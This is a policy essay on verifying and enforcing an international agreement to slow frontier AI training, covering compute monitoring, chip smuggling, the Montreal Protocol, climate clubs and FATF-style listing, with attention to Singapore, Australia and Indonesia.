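|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.4 MW | 80 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4 MW | 790 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 40 MW | 7,900 |

Newer chips do more work each, so a developer that had them would need fewer.

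A four-megawatt training run would use about 0.3% of Singapore's data-centre capacity and less than 0.4% of Australia's. It would use around 1% in Johor, the Malaysian state across the causeway from Singapore, where several hundred megawatts were running by 2025. It would stand out more on Batam, which has only tens of megawatts. Each of the four operators that Singapore chose in August 2026 is due to get 50 megawatts, enough for about a dozen such runs at once. A developer could therefore use one hall of an ordinary data centre instead of building a secret one, and the owner might not know what the customer was training.

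If the developer built its own facility, satellites would probably miss it. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, mainly because of their large cooling equipment. In one test, a program that searched such images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. At 1,000 chips the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but a state that tried hard might conceal a site with well over 10,000 chips.

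Electricity records have a similar weakness. AI training uses power steadily, but so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and telephone exchanges. The 10²⁶ run would be difficult to hide from a power company because it would draw 40 megawatts, but the run that reaches the limit in the MIRI draft treaty would draw only 0.4 megawatts and look like any medium-sized business.

Verification therefore becomes much harder as the limit falls, and improvements in training methods keep giving governments reason to lower it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect searching for hidden chips to fail first, well before tracking new chips or monitoring known ones. Small hidden sites may be less useful than they seem, however. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that someone with a small secret data centre would still want to use large monitored ones, because most of the world's compute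 is there.

### What the chips are doing

Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out whether a company is using them to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. The chips could sign a record of each job, including the code and data that produced a model. This would give the most detailed evidence, but it relies on security features that hackers have repeatedly broken. Baker and colleagues cite 55 flaws found in 2024 in similar security technology from Intel and AMD. Inspectors might also distrust a chip that the other side had designed. Replacing 4 million insecure H100s would cost about $120 billion.

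Separate devices avoid some of these problems. They could record a sample of the data passing between chips, or measure the power each server uses. Inspectors could then rerun random pieces of the declared training on their own chips and check that they got about the same result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world, so that the two sides would not need a processor they both trusted. This would require far fewer devices than installing one for every chip, but somebody would still have to work out whether the declared job could have produced the recorded traffic.

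A developer could try to disguise forbidden training as permitted work, or hide it within the margin of error. Power readings and network samples are imprecise, and the 3,200 chips in the example would be only about 3% of a data centre with 100,000. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem at large plutonium plants. Governments could require more precise measurements from bigger data centres, or divide each data centre into sections and account for each section separately.

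In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that rules on what data centres compute could not be verified today, but could be after about five years of serious effort. They think engineers might design and install separate monitoring devices in as little as several months, whereas new features inside chips would take years to spread. This timetable is more encouraging for a long-lasting agreement than for a government that wants to slow AI next year.

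A complete halt would be easier to check than a slowdown, because inspectors can confirm that a building has no power much more easily than they can confirm that 100,000 busy chips are doing only permitted work. Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutting a facility down as the last resort when monitoring leaves doubts. A government that wants its hospitals and banks to keep using AI has to check what the chips are being used for.

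### People who would know

Cheating on a large scale usually takes many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 people whom OpenAI credited with work on GPT-4, not including Microsoft staff, and 1,254 whom Google credited for Gemini. An agreement could give such employees regual private meetings with inspectors, anonymous ways to report violations, and financial rewards for doing so. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and compare their answers. Governments could set this up quickly because it needs no new technology.

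It is uncertain how well whistleblowing would work. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and stayed largely hidden for some 15 years, though its scientists lived in a police state where they could lose their freedom for talking. An engineer in San Francisco takes a much smaller risk by speaking out than one in a closed military laboratory, so whistleblowing would probably reveal more about open countries than about secretive ones. AI may also make whistleblowing less effective, because as it takes over more research, a developer will need fewer people to break an agreement, and so fewer will be able to report it.

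National intelligence agencies depend less on the cooperation of the country being checked. Smaller parties could rely on the United States and China watching each other closely, as Baker and colleagues suggest. Australia, which shares intelligence with the United States, would find this easier than Indonesia, which would have more reason to want an international inspectorate whose evidence it could examine itself.

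### Servers that pass through and chips for rent

A case in Singapore's courts shows why countries without frontier developers matter for verification. In July 2026 prosecutors charged four firms with making false representations about servers, after the authorities seized S$56 million in assets. Investigators believe the servers, which were made by Dell and Super Micro and may contain Nvidia AI chips, went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). In November a fifth individual faced 41 charges. The charges against the others include fraud and money laundering (Tan, 2026, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*).

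AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) links the latest charges to 917 servers, and CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) reports that they concern money laundering by two companies in which the man was a key officer. These are still allegations. If each server held eight AI chips, as is common, the total would be more than 7,300 chips, enough for two training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP at once.

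Singapore does not generally enforce another country's unilateral export controls. Its prosecutors can act when somebody lies to a supplier about where servers are going, but a seller who had not lied could send them on without committing that offence. An AI agreement would need to make the unreported transfer itself illegal in every transit country. Singapore already has laws of this kind for goods that could be used in nuclear weapons.

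However, a company that can rent chips does not need to smuggle them. A Chinese company can train a model over the internet on chips in Singapore or Johor and then download the weights. Location checks would not detect this, because every chip would still be where its owner had registered it.

The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), tried to close this gap with its chip rule of November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer later. Data centres that already provide such a customer with compute above the "significant"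 threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

"Significant" here means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the rate in the earlier example, 760 chips would complete 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six weeks and almost 10²⁵ in a year. A Chinese customer could therefore stay just below the American threshold and still train a model that the MIRI draft would ban. The rule does count linked data centres that work as one together, which should make it harder to split a job between Singapore and Batam.

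The bigger problem for a slowdown agreement is that the rule depends on who the customer is. An American company could train whatever it liked in the same building. An agreement to limit development would have to require checks on what every large customer was training, and the results would have to go to all the parties instead of only to the US government.

The host government is in the best position to collect that information. It can require cloud companies to identify their customers and record how many chips each one uses, and it can let inspectors in. Avellar and Grunewald rate identity checks on buyers as well established but only moderately effective, since a customer can use another company to conceal its identity. Audits of how much compute a cloud company has provided to each customer are newer and more intrusive. Baker and colleagues suggest that hosts also be required to report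 violations on their own territory. A government that reports a violation is probably not involved in it, and failing to report one would give other parties a reason to investigate.

Checking compliance would require Singapore, Australia and Indonesia to build up inspectorates for work that mostly belongs to foreign companies. It would also give them some influence, because neither the United States nor China could fully verify the agreement without their help.

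### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

To check a training run, inspectors may need a developer's weights, code and data, which are also what a rival would most like to steal. Intelligence agencies and armed forces also use AI, sometimes in data centres they share with other users. Harack and colleagues regard this conflict between openness and security as the central political difficulty for some agreements. The same conflict helped to defeat plans for biological weapons inspections in 2001.

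One remedy is to let inspectors' tests see everything while the inspectors themselves see very little. Harack and colleagues describe how this could work:

1. While a model trains, equipment in the data centre turns the code and data into short strings of characters. Nobody can work backwards from a string to the original, but any change to the original would produce a different string.
2. The developer gives these strings to the inspectors straight away and keeps the code and data.
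3. Later, the developer loads the code and data into a neutral data centre, which both sides have built, checked and guarded together.
4. Computers there recreate the strings. If they match the ones the inspectors already have, the developer has supplied the real material.
5. The inspectors' tests run on it, and only the result comes out, such as whether the training stayed below the limit.

This would also avoid telling a rival how far ahead a developer is, which could make a race more dangerous.

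Some of the technology already exists. Several chip makers offer "confidential computing", which lets two parties run a program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test a model privately. But a pilot between friendly organisations is much easier than an inspection between rivals with skilled hackers. The security flaws in present chips are also a risk, since a leak from the neutral data centre could expose several countries' best models at once.

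Governments can reduce the problem by keeping military systems out of commercial data centres, so that inspectors have no reason to go near those systems. They would also have to agree on where to put the neutral data centre. Singapore has good relations with both the United States and China, and a site for running tests would need far less of its scarce land and power than one for training models. Both countries would still want their own guards at the site.

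## Bringing unequal countries in: trade terms, aid and access

Verification does not bring in new members, so an agreement has to penalise countries that stay out or reward those that join. In Barrett's example of ten equal countries, the fourth country to join would be 1.5 units worse off than if it stayed out, so the penalty or reward would have to be worth at least 1.5 units.

Suppose each member limits its trade with outsiders, so that every outsider loses 0.3 per member. With three members, an outsider loses only 0.9, which is too little to make it join. With six, it loses 1.8, which is enough to make a seventh country join, and the rest follow. Trade limits therefore work only after enough countries have joined for other reasons. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the restricted chemicals, had ratified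 it.

### How the ozone treaty reached 198 parties

The chemicals were mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In the upper atmosphere they release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The 1987 treaty required rich countries to halve their consumption of CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments changed this to a full ban and moved the deadline up to 1996.

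The Montreal Protocol's trade rules are in *Article 4* of the amended text, published by the UN Environment Programme. Parties had to stop importing the main CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also had to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those from non-parties. They could not give new subsidies or loans for exports that would help a non-party make the chemicals. A factory that moved to a country outside the treaty would therefore lose most of its customers. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and electrical goods, joined in 1992 partly because of these rules.

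The parties could exempt a non-party that met the treaty's limits and supplied data to prove it, so a government could avoid the trade bans without signing the treaty.

Developing countries worried instead about the cost of complying. The WTO's *International export regulations and controls* lists this concern among the main issues in the negotiations, along with those countries' membership. Under Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol (1987), a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year could delay its cuts by ten years to meet "basic domestic needs". Many rich countries were using around a kilogram per person.

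China and India still stayed out, because a delay would not give them money for new factories. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, financed by the richer countries. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The fund pays only the extra cost of switching. If a refrigerator factory needs $500,000 of new equipment that will save it $100,000, the fund might pay $400,000. The fund has also paid for a small ozone office in most developing countries, so that someone in the government knows the rules and collects the data.

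All this was affordable because CFCs had substitutes. Chemical companies developed other gases for refrigerators, aerosol makers switched to hydrocarbons, and some electronics firms found they could skip the cleaning step. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that controls would cost the United States about $21 billion over the long term and bring benefits of more than $1 trillion, mostly from fewer cancers, even if no other country acted. Some of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties agreed to reduce those too.

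| Year | Parties | Fund budget for the three-year period | Emissions of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 30 | None yet | More than 300,000 tonnes |
| 2009 | 196 | $400 million | About 54,000 tonnes |
| 2019 | 198 | $500 million | About 52,000 tonnes |

The budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million, and the total since 1991 is roughly $5 billion. Countries have stopped making and using about 99% of the chemicals the treaty set out to eliminate. Most remaining emissions come from old foam and equipment. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

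It is hard to tell how much the trade bans and the money each contributed to the Montreal Protocol's success. The bans gave exporters a reason to join, but China and India joined only after they were promised money. Both measures would have worked less well if there had been no substitute for CFCs in refrigerators.

### Three countries, three timetables

Australia ratified the Montreal Protocol in 1989 and passed a law that year to carry it out. As a rich country, it had no grace period. It ended nearly all its use of CFCs by 1996 and has paid into the treaty's fund for developing countries.

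Singapore joined the Montreal Protocol in January 1989. The treaty classed it as a developing country, but its electronics factories used so much CFC solvent that consumption per person was far above 0.3 kilograms, the limit for claiming the ten-year delay allowed to developing countries. The government gave out half of the import quota according to past use and auctioned the other half. CFC prices rose, and the firms that could switch most cheaply did so first. Singapore banned CFC imports from 1996, on the rich countries' timetable. It has followed the developing countries' timetable for later chemicals, but has not taken money from the treaty's Multilateral Fund.

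Indonesia joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992 and qualified for the full grace period. The protocol's fund spent tens of millions of dollars there, much of it on converting factories that made foam and refrigerators. Indonesia stopped importing CFCs at the end of 2007, two years before its deadline.

An AI agreement could similarly base countries' obligations on measured use as well as wealth. Singapore has about 230 watts of data-centre capacity per resident, compared with roughly 36 in Australia and 1 in Indonesia. On that measure, Singapore would again have to act early, while Indonesia would get time and help.

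### Cheating on a successful treaty

In 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although governments had reported figures showing that production practically ended in 2010.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam makers in China. Eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan showed that 40% to 60% of the global increase came from eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, but nobody has fully explained the rest.

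The fund had earlier agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories. After the findings, Chinese officials inspected foam makers, destroyed illegal production equipment and tightened controls on raw materials. By 2019, global emissions had returned to about their previous level. The episode probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery by no more than a few years.

The governments' own reports had missed the cheating. Scientists caught it because CFC-11 from any factory mixes into air that anyone can sample, whereas a secret training run leaves no such trace.

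### What AI shares with CFCs

Like CFCs in the 1980s, frontier models come from a few large companies. Their production depends on chips and chipmaking machines, which customs officers can stop at the border. A country without these goods would find it slow and expensive to make its own, so parties could put real pressure on countries outside the agreement.

But a finished model can cross borders over the internet. A ten-year exemption for frontier training in Indonesia would also be far more dangerous than a similar exemption for CFCs in a small country. Ozone loss depends on the total quantity of CFCs, so a small country could keep using them for ten years without doing much harm, whereas the release of one open-weight model could undo everyone else's restraint. Extra time is much safer for duties such as registering the chips in university laboratories.

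Evidence of ozone loss was also strong in the treaty's early years. But governments still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI will be, so fewer of them would restrain their companies out of self-interest.

The biggest difference is that advanced AI models have no cheap substitute. Refrigerators worked without CFCs, and the companies that had made CFCs could earn money from the replacements. A company that gives up a more capable model has no safe product that does the same work. The closest alternatives are older models and specialised systems, such as those that predict protein shapes. These may be enough for a clinic that wants to translate patient records, but not for a bank whose attackers have newer models.

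### What an AI agreement could offer

The most valuable offer would probably be guaranteed access to tested models. Once a model had passed its tests, developers would have to supply it to customers in every member country on the same terms, and no government could cut off a member without publishing a safety finding that other institutes could check. This guarantee would have mattered greatly to customers in Jakarta in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours. The United States would have to give up a power it has only just begun to use.

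Members could also share compute. The Javanese training run described earlier needs 2.1 × 10²² FLOP. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one H100 would take about 14,600 hours, and 100 would take about six days. At $3 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $44,000. A fund could pay for hundreds of such projects for less than the price of one frontier training run. This would help Indonesia adapt models, but it would not enable the country to build a rival to OpenAI.

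Training evaluators would cost even less. The Multilateral Fund's support for ozone offices is a good precedent for funding an AI safety institute in Jakarta, which could explain test results to a cabinet that might not trust a report from London. Australia and Singapore already have institutes that could train its staff.

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed a "windfall clause", in which AI companies promise to give away part of any profits above a certain share of the world economy. That promise is easier to make before anyone knows who will get rich. But a developer that spends its income on chips may report no profit for years, so a charge on revenue would pay out sooner. If developers earned $200 billion a year, a 1% charge would raise $2 billion, about six times the Multilateral Fund's current yearly budget. Divided equally among the 6.5 billion people in developing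 countries, that would be 31 cents each, or $88 million for Indonesia.

Finally, members could sell advanced chips only to countries that had joined, much as the ozone treaty stopped exports of CFCs to non-parties. This would soon affect Singapore. The 200 megawatts of data centre capacity it awarded in August 2026 could power about 170,000 chips, and without imports the new data centres would be half empty. Members could also copy the ozone treaty's exemption for non-parties that followed its rules, and sell to any country that registered its chips and admitted inspectors. That would suit a government willing to follow the rules but reluctant to sign an agreement that looked American.

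A chip ban is weaker if countries outside the agreement can buy from another supplier. China makes its own AI chips, and although they are less capable than Nvidia's, a ban that shut out too many countries would give Chinese manufacturers more customers.

### Nordhaus's club

*How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (Foreign Affairs, 2020) argues that the voluntary design of the Kyoto and Paris climate agreements encourages free riding. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club with a more general penalty. Its members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

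In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) modelled which countries would join a climate agreement. Without penalties for staying out, the only stable groups made minimal cuts in emissions. A small tariff on non-members could keep a large group stable, but the tariff had to be higher when the promised cuts were more expensive.

The tariff also addresses a weakness in Barrett's example, where members would not carry out their threat because doing so would hurt them too. A country that buys a lot from abroad can gain slightly from a small tariff, because it collects the revenue and foreign sellers lower their prices to keep its business. So members have a reason to impose the penalty. Large tariffs are less credible, since they raise prices at home and invite retaliation.

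Suppose an AI club buys half of each outsider's goods exports and charges a 3% tariff on them. The table uses rough trade figures and assumes that exporters absorb the whole tariff and keep selling as much as before.

| Country outside the club | Goods exports a year | Cost of the tariff | Share of its economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore (small) | $500 billion | $7.5 billion | 1.3% |
| Australia (medium) | $340 billion | $5.1 billion | 0.3% |
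| Indonesia (medium) | $280 billion | $4.2 billion | 0.3% |
| United States (large) | $2.2 trillion | $33 billion | 0.1% |

The figure for Singapore is too high, because many of its exports are foreign goods passing through its port. Singapore would still almost certainly join, because it depends heavily on trade, has no frontier developer to slow down and already wants common rules. Australia and Indonesia would weigh $4 billion to $5 billion a year against the cost of registering chips and waiting longer for new models. A short release delay would probably cost them less than that, but a long halt might cost more.

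The tariff would have little effect on the United States. Its technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI data centres, and it could retaliate with its own tariffs. A club could therefore use tariffs to bring in countries that host or use AI, but it would need another way to restrain a country that leads in building it.

### Would a slowdown lock in the leaders' advantage?

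Indonesia's government could object that such an agreement is unfair. American and Chinese companies reached the frontier with no international limit on their training, and their governments would be calling further progress dangerous and asking everyone to stop only after those companies had taken the lead. Under a cap like the one in the MIRI draft, the leading companies could keep running the large models they already have, but a newcomer could never legally train one.

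The delay would also hurt poorer countries more. Australia has about four doctors for every thousand people and Indonesia has fewer than one, so a model that can reliably diagnose illness would matter far more in a village in Sulawesi than in Melbourne. If AI would add one percentage point a year to Indonesia's growth, and an agreement postponed this by three years, the economy would be about 3% smaller than it could have been, a loss of about $42 billion a year at its present size. The $88 million from the revenue charge would replace about 0.2% of that. Indonesia did little to create the danger and would have had little say in the length of the delay.

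One reply is that a race does not help the countries that are behind. Without limits, the leaders use their best models to build better ones, and the gap may widen. If only the frontier slows, followers can catch up to the limit. This is a good answer if the limit is above what followers can do, but not if it is far below the leaders' existing models, as MIRI's is.

Another reply is that most of the benefits Indonesia can get over the next few years will come from using existing models in clinics, schools and small firms, which slowing the next generation of models would not stop. If the slowdown removed only a tenth of the assumed gain in growth, Indonesia would lose about $4 billion a year instead of $42 billion. That is still far more than any likely aid, so guaranteed access matters more than a share of the revenue.

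Poorer countries would also suffer from a disaster that the agreement is meant to prevent. A bank in Surabaya has fewer security staff than one in Sydney, and a poorer government has less to spend on repairing the damage. But this supports a slowdown only if the slowdown lowers the risk, and an Indonesian minister might reasonably ask for better evidence of that than a forecast from a company that is already ahead in AI.

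The objection is strong against a permanent cap with no promise of access, but much weaker against a delay of a few months for frontier models, as long as poorer countries can use the tested models on equal terms and vote on any extension.

### Indonesia's choice

Indonesia has already had to weigh rival offers. On 16 July 2026 it was among 29 countries that signed an agreement to establish the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. Yuniar (2026) reported in *Indonesia’s AI ambitions test US-China balancing act* that Indonesia hoped to gain training, infrastructure and a larger role in AI governance. At the launch, President Xi Jinping spoke against countries that put their own security above that of others. Analysts warned that joining could limit Indonesia's access to American models.

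Indonesia is still in talks about joining Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI and supply chains that includes Singapore and Australia. Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister for economic affairs, does not think Chinese and American AI initiatives necessarily conflict, because their priorities differ. ANTARA News' *Indonesia sees room for both China and US AI initiatives* (2026) quotes him calling AI "a neutral and non-political tool".

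But Indonesia also signed a trade agreement with the United States in February. It would lower the general tariff on Indonesian goods from 32% to 19%, as WIFC, an American radio station, reported, and exempt more than 1,800 products. Under Article 3.3 of the *Indonesia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026), Indonesia "shall communicate with the United States" before entering digital trade agreements that could jeopardise American interests. This is weaker than the duty to "consult" that Yuniar describes. The article gives the United States neither a veto nor a waiting period, and a body for cooperation on AI may not count as a digital trade agreement.

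Article 5.3 also allows the United States to end the deal and restore the earlier tariff if Indonesia makes a new bilateral free trade or preferential economic agreement with a country that jeopardises essential American interests, and consultations fail. This clause would probably not apply to an AI agreement among many countries, because it would not be bilateral. But that gives Indonesia little protection, since either side may end the deal with 30 days' notice.

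Other clauses could affect an AI agreement more directly. Indonesia may not discriminate against American digital services, so it could hold back an untested American model only if it treated Chinese and Indonesian models the same way. It also may not make American companies hand over source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business. Regulators can still demand source code for a specific investigation or inspection, with safeguards against leaks, but requiring every developer to open its model to testers before release might break the trade agreement. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), a comparison by an American technology industry association, finds a ban on digital discrimination in all ten recent American agreements of this kind, including those with Malaysia and Taiwan.

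The agreement takes effect 90 days after both governments confirm that their legal procedures are complete. In August, Indonesia was still aiming to finish its procedures by the end of the year, as Ariesta (2026) reported in *Tarif Resiprokal RI-AS Ditargetkan Selesai Tahun Ini, Kerja Paksa Kena 10 Persen*. ANTARA News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026) still called the agreement "proposed" in October. Indonesian exports to the United States were worth $31 billion in 2025, so the government has good reason to be careful even before the clauses bind it.

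The agreement offers a loose version of chip supply in exchange for cooperation. Indonesia must align with American export controls and make sure its companies do not undermine them. In return, the United States "may take such cooperation into account" when it applies those controls. Nine months after the signing, the Commerce Department put Indonesia on the list of countries that need licences for advanced chips.

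The tariff is no more secure, since the agreement lets either side impose new tariffs to remedy unfair trade or protect its security. On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed new tariffs of up to 18% on Indonesian goods. Singapore, which had joined Pax Silica, would face 20%, according to ANTARA News' *Indonesia to pursue dialogue with US over proposed 18 percent tariff* (2026). Neither rate is final, and the proposal concerns industrial overcapacity, not AI. But Indonesian officials deciding whether to join Pax Silica can see that joining did not spare Singapore a higher proposed rate than Indonesia's.

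## Making countries keep to the rules

A country that joins an AI agreement for its benefits may later break the rules, and no authority stands above states to stop it. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can order sanctions, but China and the United States can veto any that would hurt them. Other governments and companies therefore have to punish violators, and doing so often hurts them too. For that reason, the members of Barrett's hypothetical treaty would not carry out their threats to punish violators.

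Controls on money laundering partly avoid this problem, because banks punish careless countries mainly to protect themselves.

### How the grey list works

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. It is not based on a treaty, and its 40 recommendations, such as making banks identify their customers, are not binding under international law. But its network includes more than 200 jurisdictions and observers, according to FATF (2026).

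Governments evaluate each other using teams of about five legal, financial and police experts from other countries. Each team studies a government's laws and visits for about ten working days. It grades the laws against each recommendation, and the results against 11 goals, such as confiscating criminals' money. The government can dispute the findings before FATF's members adopt them, which happens at least 27 weeks after the visit.

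A country that does badly usually has a year to improve. If it doesn't, it agrees an action plan with FATF and goes on a public "grey list" until it has carried out the plan. A country that refuses to cooperate can go on the blacklist. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar were on the blacklist in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). FATF asks other countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and to check dealings with Myanmar more closely.

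Many banks use FATF's lists in the automated systems that determine how closely they examine a transaction, as Lagarda and Verastegui explain in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026). Grey-listing does not forbid any payments, but the extra checks cost money, and a bank that skips them risks a fine from its own regulator. In 2012 HSBC paid American authorities $1.9 billion, partly because Mexican drug cartels had laundered money through it. Some banks decide that customers in a listed country are not worth the expense and risk. Each bank makes that decision for itself, so diplomats cannot easily persuade them all to reverse it.

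### What a listing costs

The best-known estimate comes from an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021). It estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, based on quarterly data from 2000 to 2017, mostly for emerging and developing economies.

Countries with weak financial controls often have other problems that deter investors, so a simple comparison would overstate the list's effect. Kida and Paetzold considered 2,842 possible control variables, built from data such as interest rates, credit ratings and commodity prices. An ordinary regression cannot handle that many, so they used lasso, a machine-learning method that discards variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to find which variables predicted capital flows and again to find which predicted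 listing, then controlled for every variable selected in either run.

The 7.6% is a share of quarterly GDP, not annual GDP. Indonesia produces about $350 billion a quarter, so an average effect there would reduce inflows by about $27 billion in a quarter. Listings made up only 0.7% of the observations, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.6% to 10.5%. The main result covers three quarters on either side of the announcement, and the estimate falls to 4.8% with one quarter on either side. Inflows also tended to recover after the first shock.

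Lagarda and Verastegui, at the Inter-American Development Bank, used newer data and found a smaller fall in flows, of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, which for Indonesia would be roughly $5 billion to $9 billion a quarter. They also found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at the moment of publication. After a country left the list, flows recovered by only 40% to 70%, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. The smaller estimate is probably the safer guide, but it is still a heavy cost given that the list itself imposes no restrictions.

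### From the list to the table

Indonesia was on an earlier version of the list from 2001 to 2005 and returned in February 2010. In February 2012 FATF moved it to a harsher list, which Indonesian officials called a blacklist, for countries that were not making enough progress. Indonesia passed a law against terrorist financing in 2013, but FATF still found in its *Public Statement* (2014) that the country lacked adequate procedures for freezing terrorists' assets. The government issued a joint regulation on 11 February 2015, and FATF moved Indonesia back to the grey list that month. FATF removed Indonesia from the grey list in June at a meeting in Brisbane, according to the Indonesian Cabinet Secretariat's *Indonesia Out from the List of Countries* (2015).

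Australia held FATF's presidency at the time. It also hosts the secretariat of the Asia/Pacific Group, the regional body through which Indonesia took part before it could join FATF. In October 2023 Indonesia became the 40th member, at a meeting chaired by T. Raja Kumar of Singapore, as Azka and Fadly reported in *Indonesia's Efforts to Eradicate Black Money* (2023). President Joko Widodo hoped membership would increase investors' confidence, according to Indonesia's Cabinet Secretariat's *Indonesia Becomes Full Member of FATF* (2023).

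Indonesia had its own reasons to act against terrorist financing after the Bali bombings of 2002, so FATF's list was not the only cause of its reforms. But the government issued the final regulation about two weeks before FATF moved the country to the milder list, which suggests the pressure at least affected the timing.

The threat of a listing also worked on Australia, which has never been on the list. According to Australia's Attorney-General's Department, it was one of only five jurisdictions that did not regulate lawyers, accountants, estate agents and dealers in precious metals against money laundering. It scored 0% on that part of the standards, against an average of 74% for FATF members. Parliament of Australia's *Matters raised in evidence* records officials warning of a "significant risk" of grey-listing. The advisory firm KordaMentha quoted the 7.6% figure, although Kida and Paetzold's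 data did not include Australia. Louis de Koker, a law professor, thought the fear was overdone and pointed out that no country fully complies. Parliament passed the reform in November 2024, nine years after the evaluation that found the gaps.

Singapore has much less to fear from FATF, whose May 2026 evaluation gave it three years to work through a list of improvements, without increased monitoring (*Singapore's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing*, 2026).

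### Box-ticking, poor countries and powerful ones

A government can pass the laws FATF asks for without enforcing them. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. FATF has graded results as well as laws since 2013, which helps, but results can also make a country's enforcement look better than it is. Singapore convicts 82% of the people it prosecutes for money laundering, yet most of the penalties fall on low-level "money mules", not on the professionals who organise the schemes. A fall in capital flows does not show that there is less money laundering, because some of the money may move through informal dealers or cryptocurrency instead.

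Listing can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) warns that banks may cut off a whole country, leaving ordinary people and firms without financial services. An earlier study of payment messages, cited by Kida and Paetzold, found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments from abroad. In 2024 FATF changed its criteria to focus on its own members, rich countries, and countries with financial sectors above $10 billion. It now spares the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk (FATF, 2024). Tom Keatinge of RUSI, a British research institute, thought it should also hold international financial centres to higher standards (quoted in RUSI, *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries*, 2024).

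Wealth alone does not keep a country off FATF's grey list. Monaco was on it until October 2026, and FATF added Kuwait in February 2026, according to AMLP Forum. Power may offer more protection, since FATF suspended Russia's membership after the invasion of Ukraine but has not put it on the blacklist.

The United States will be a better test. In August 2026 it permanently stopped requiring American companies to report who really owns them, as Resnikoff, Barganz and colleagues explain in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. FATF had raised the country's rating in 2024 because of that requirement, and the FACT Coalition, a campaign group, thinks the better rating is now at risk. FATF's next report on the United States is due in 2027, and Money Laundering Bulletin's *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* asks whether FATF would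 ever grey-list the country. Banks seem very unlikely to treat New York as too risky.

### A list for AI

An AI agreement could use much the same procedure. Experts from Singapore, Kenya and Canada, for example, could visit Jakarta, compare the register of chips with sales records, and ask data centres who their largest customers are. In a country with frontier developers, they would also check whether the government had ever delayed a model whose tests were unfinished. They should grade results as well as laws, because a government could pass a law creating a chip register and then leave it half empty.

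Supplier countries would have to enforce the list. Their laws could require extra checks on any chip order from a listed country, and on any large training job that a customer there wanted to run on rented chips. Nvidia, the server makers and cloud companies like Amazon and Microsoft would have a reason to be careful if their regulators could fine them for carelessness. Without that risk, a cloud company would probably ignore the list to keep the customer.

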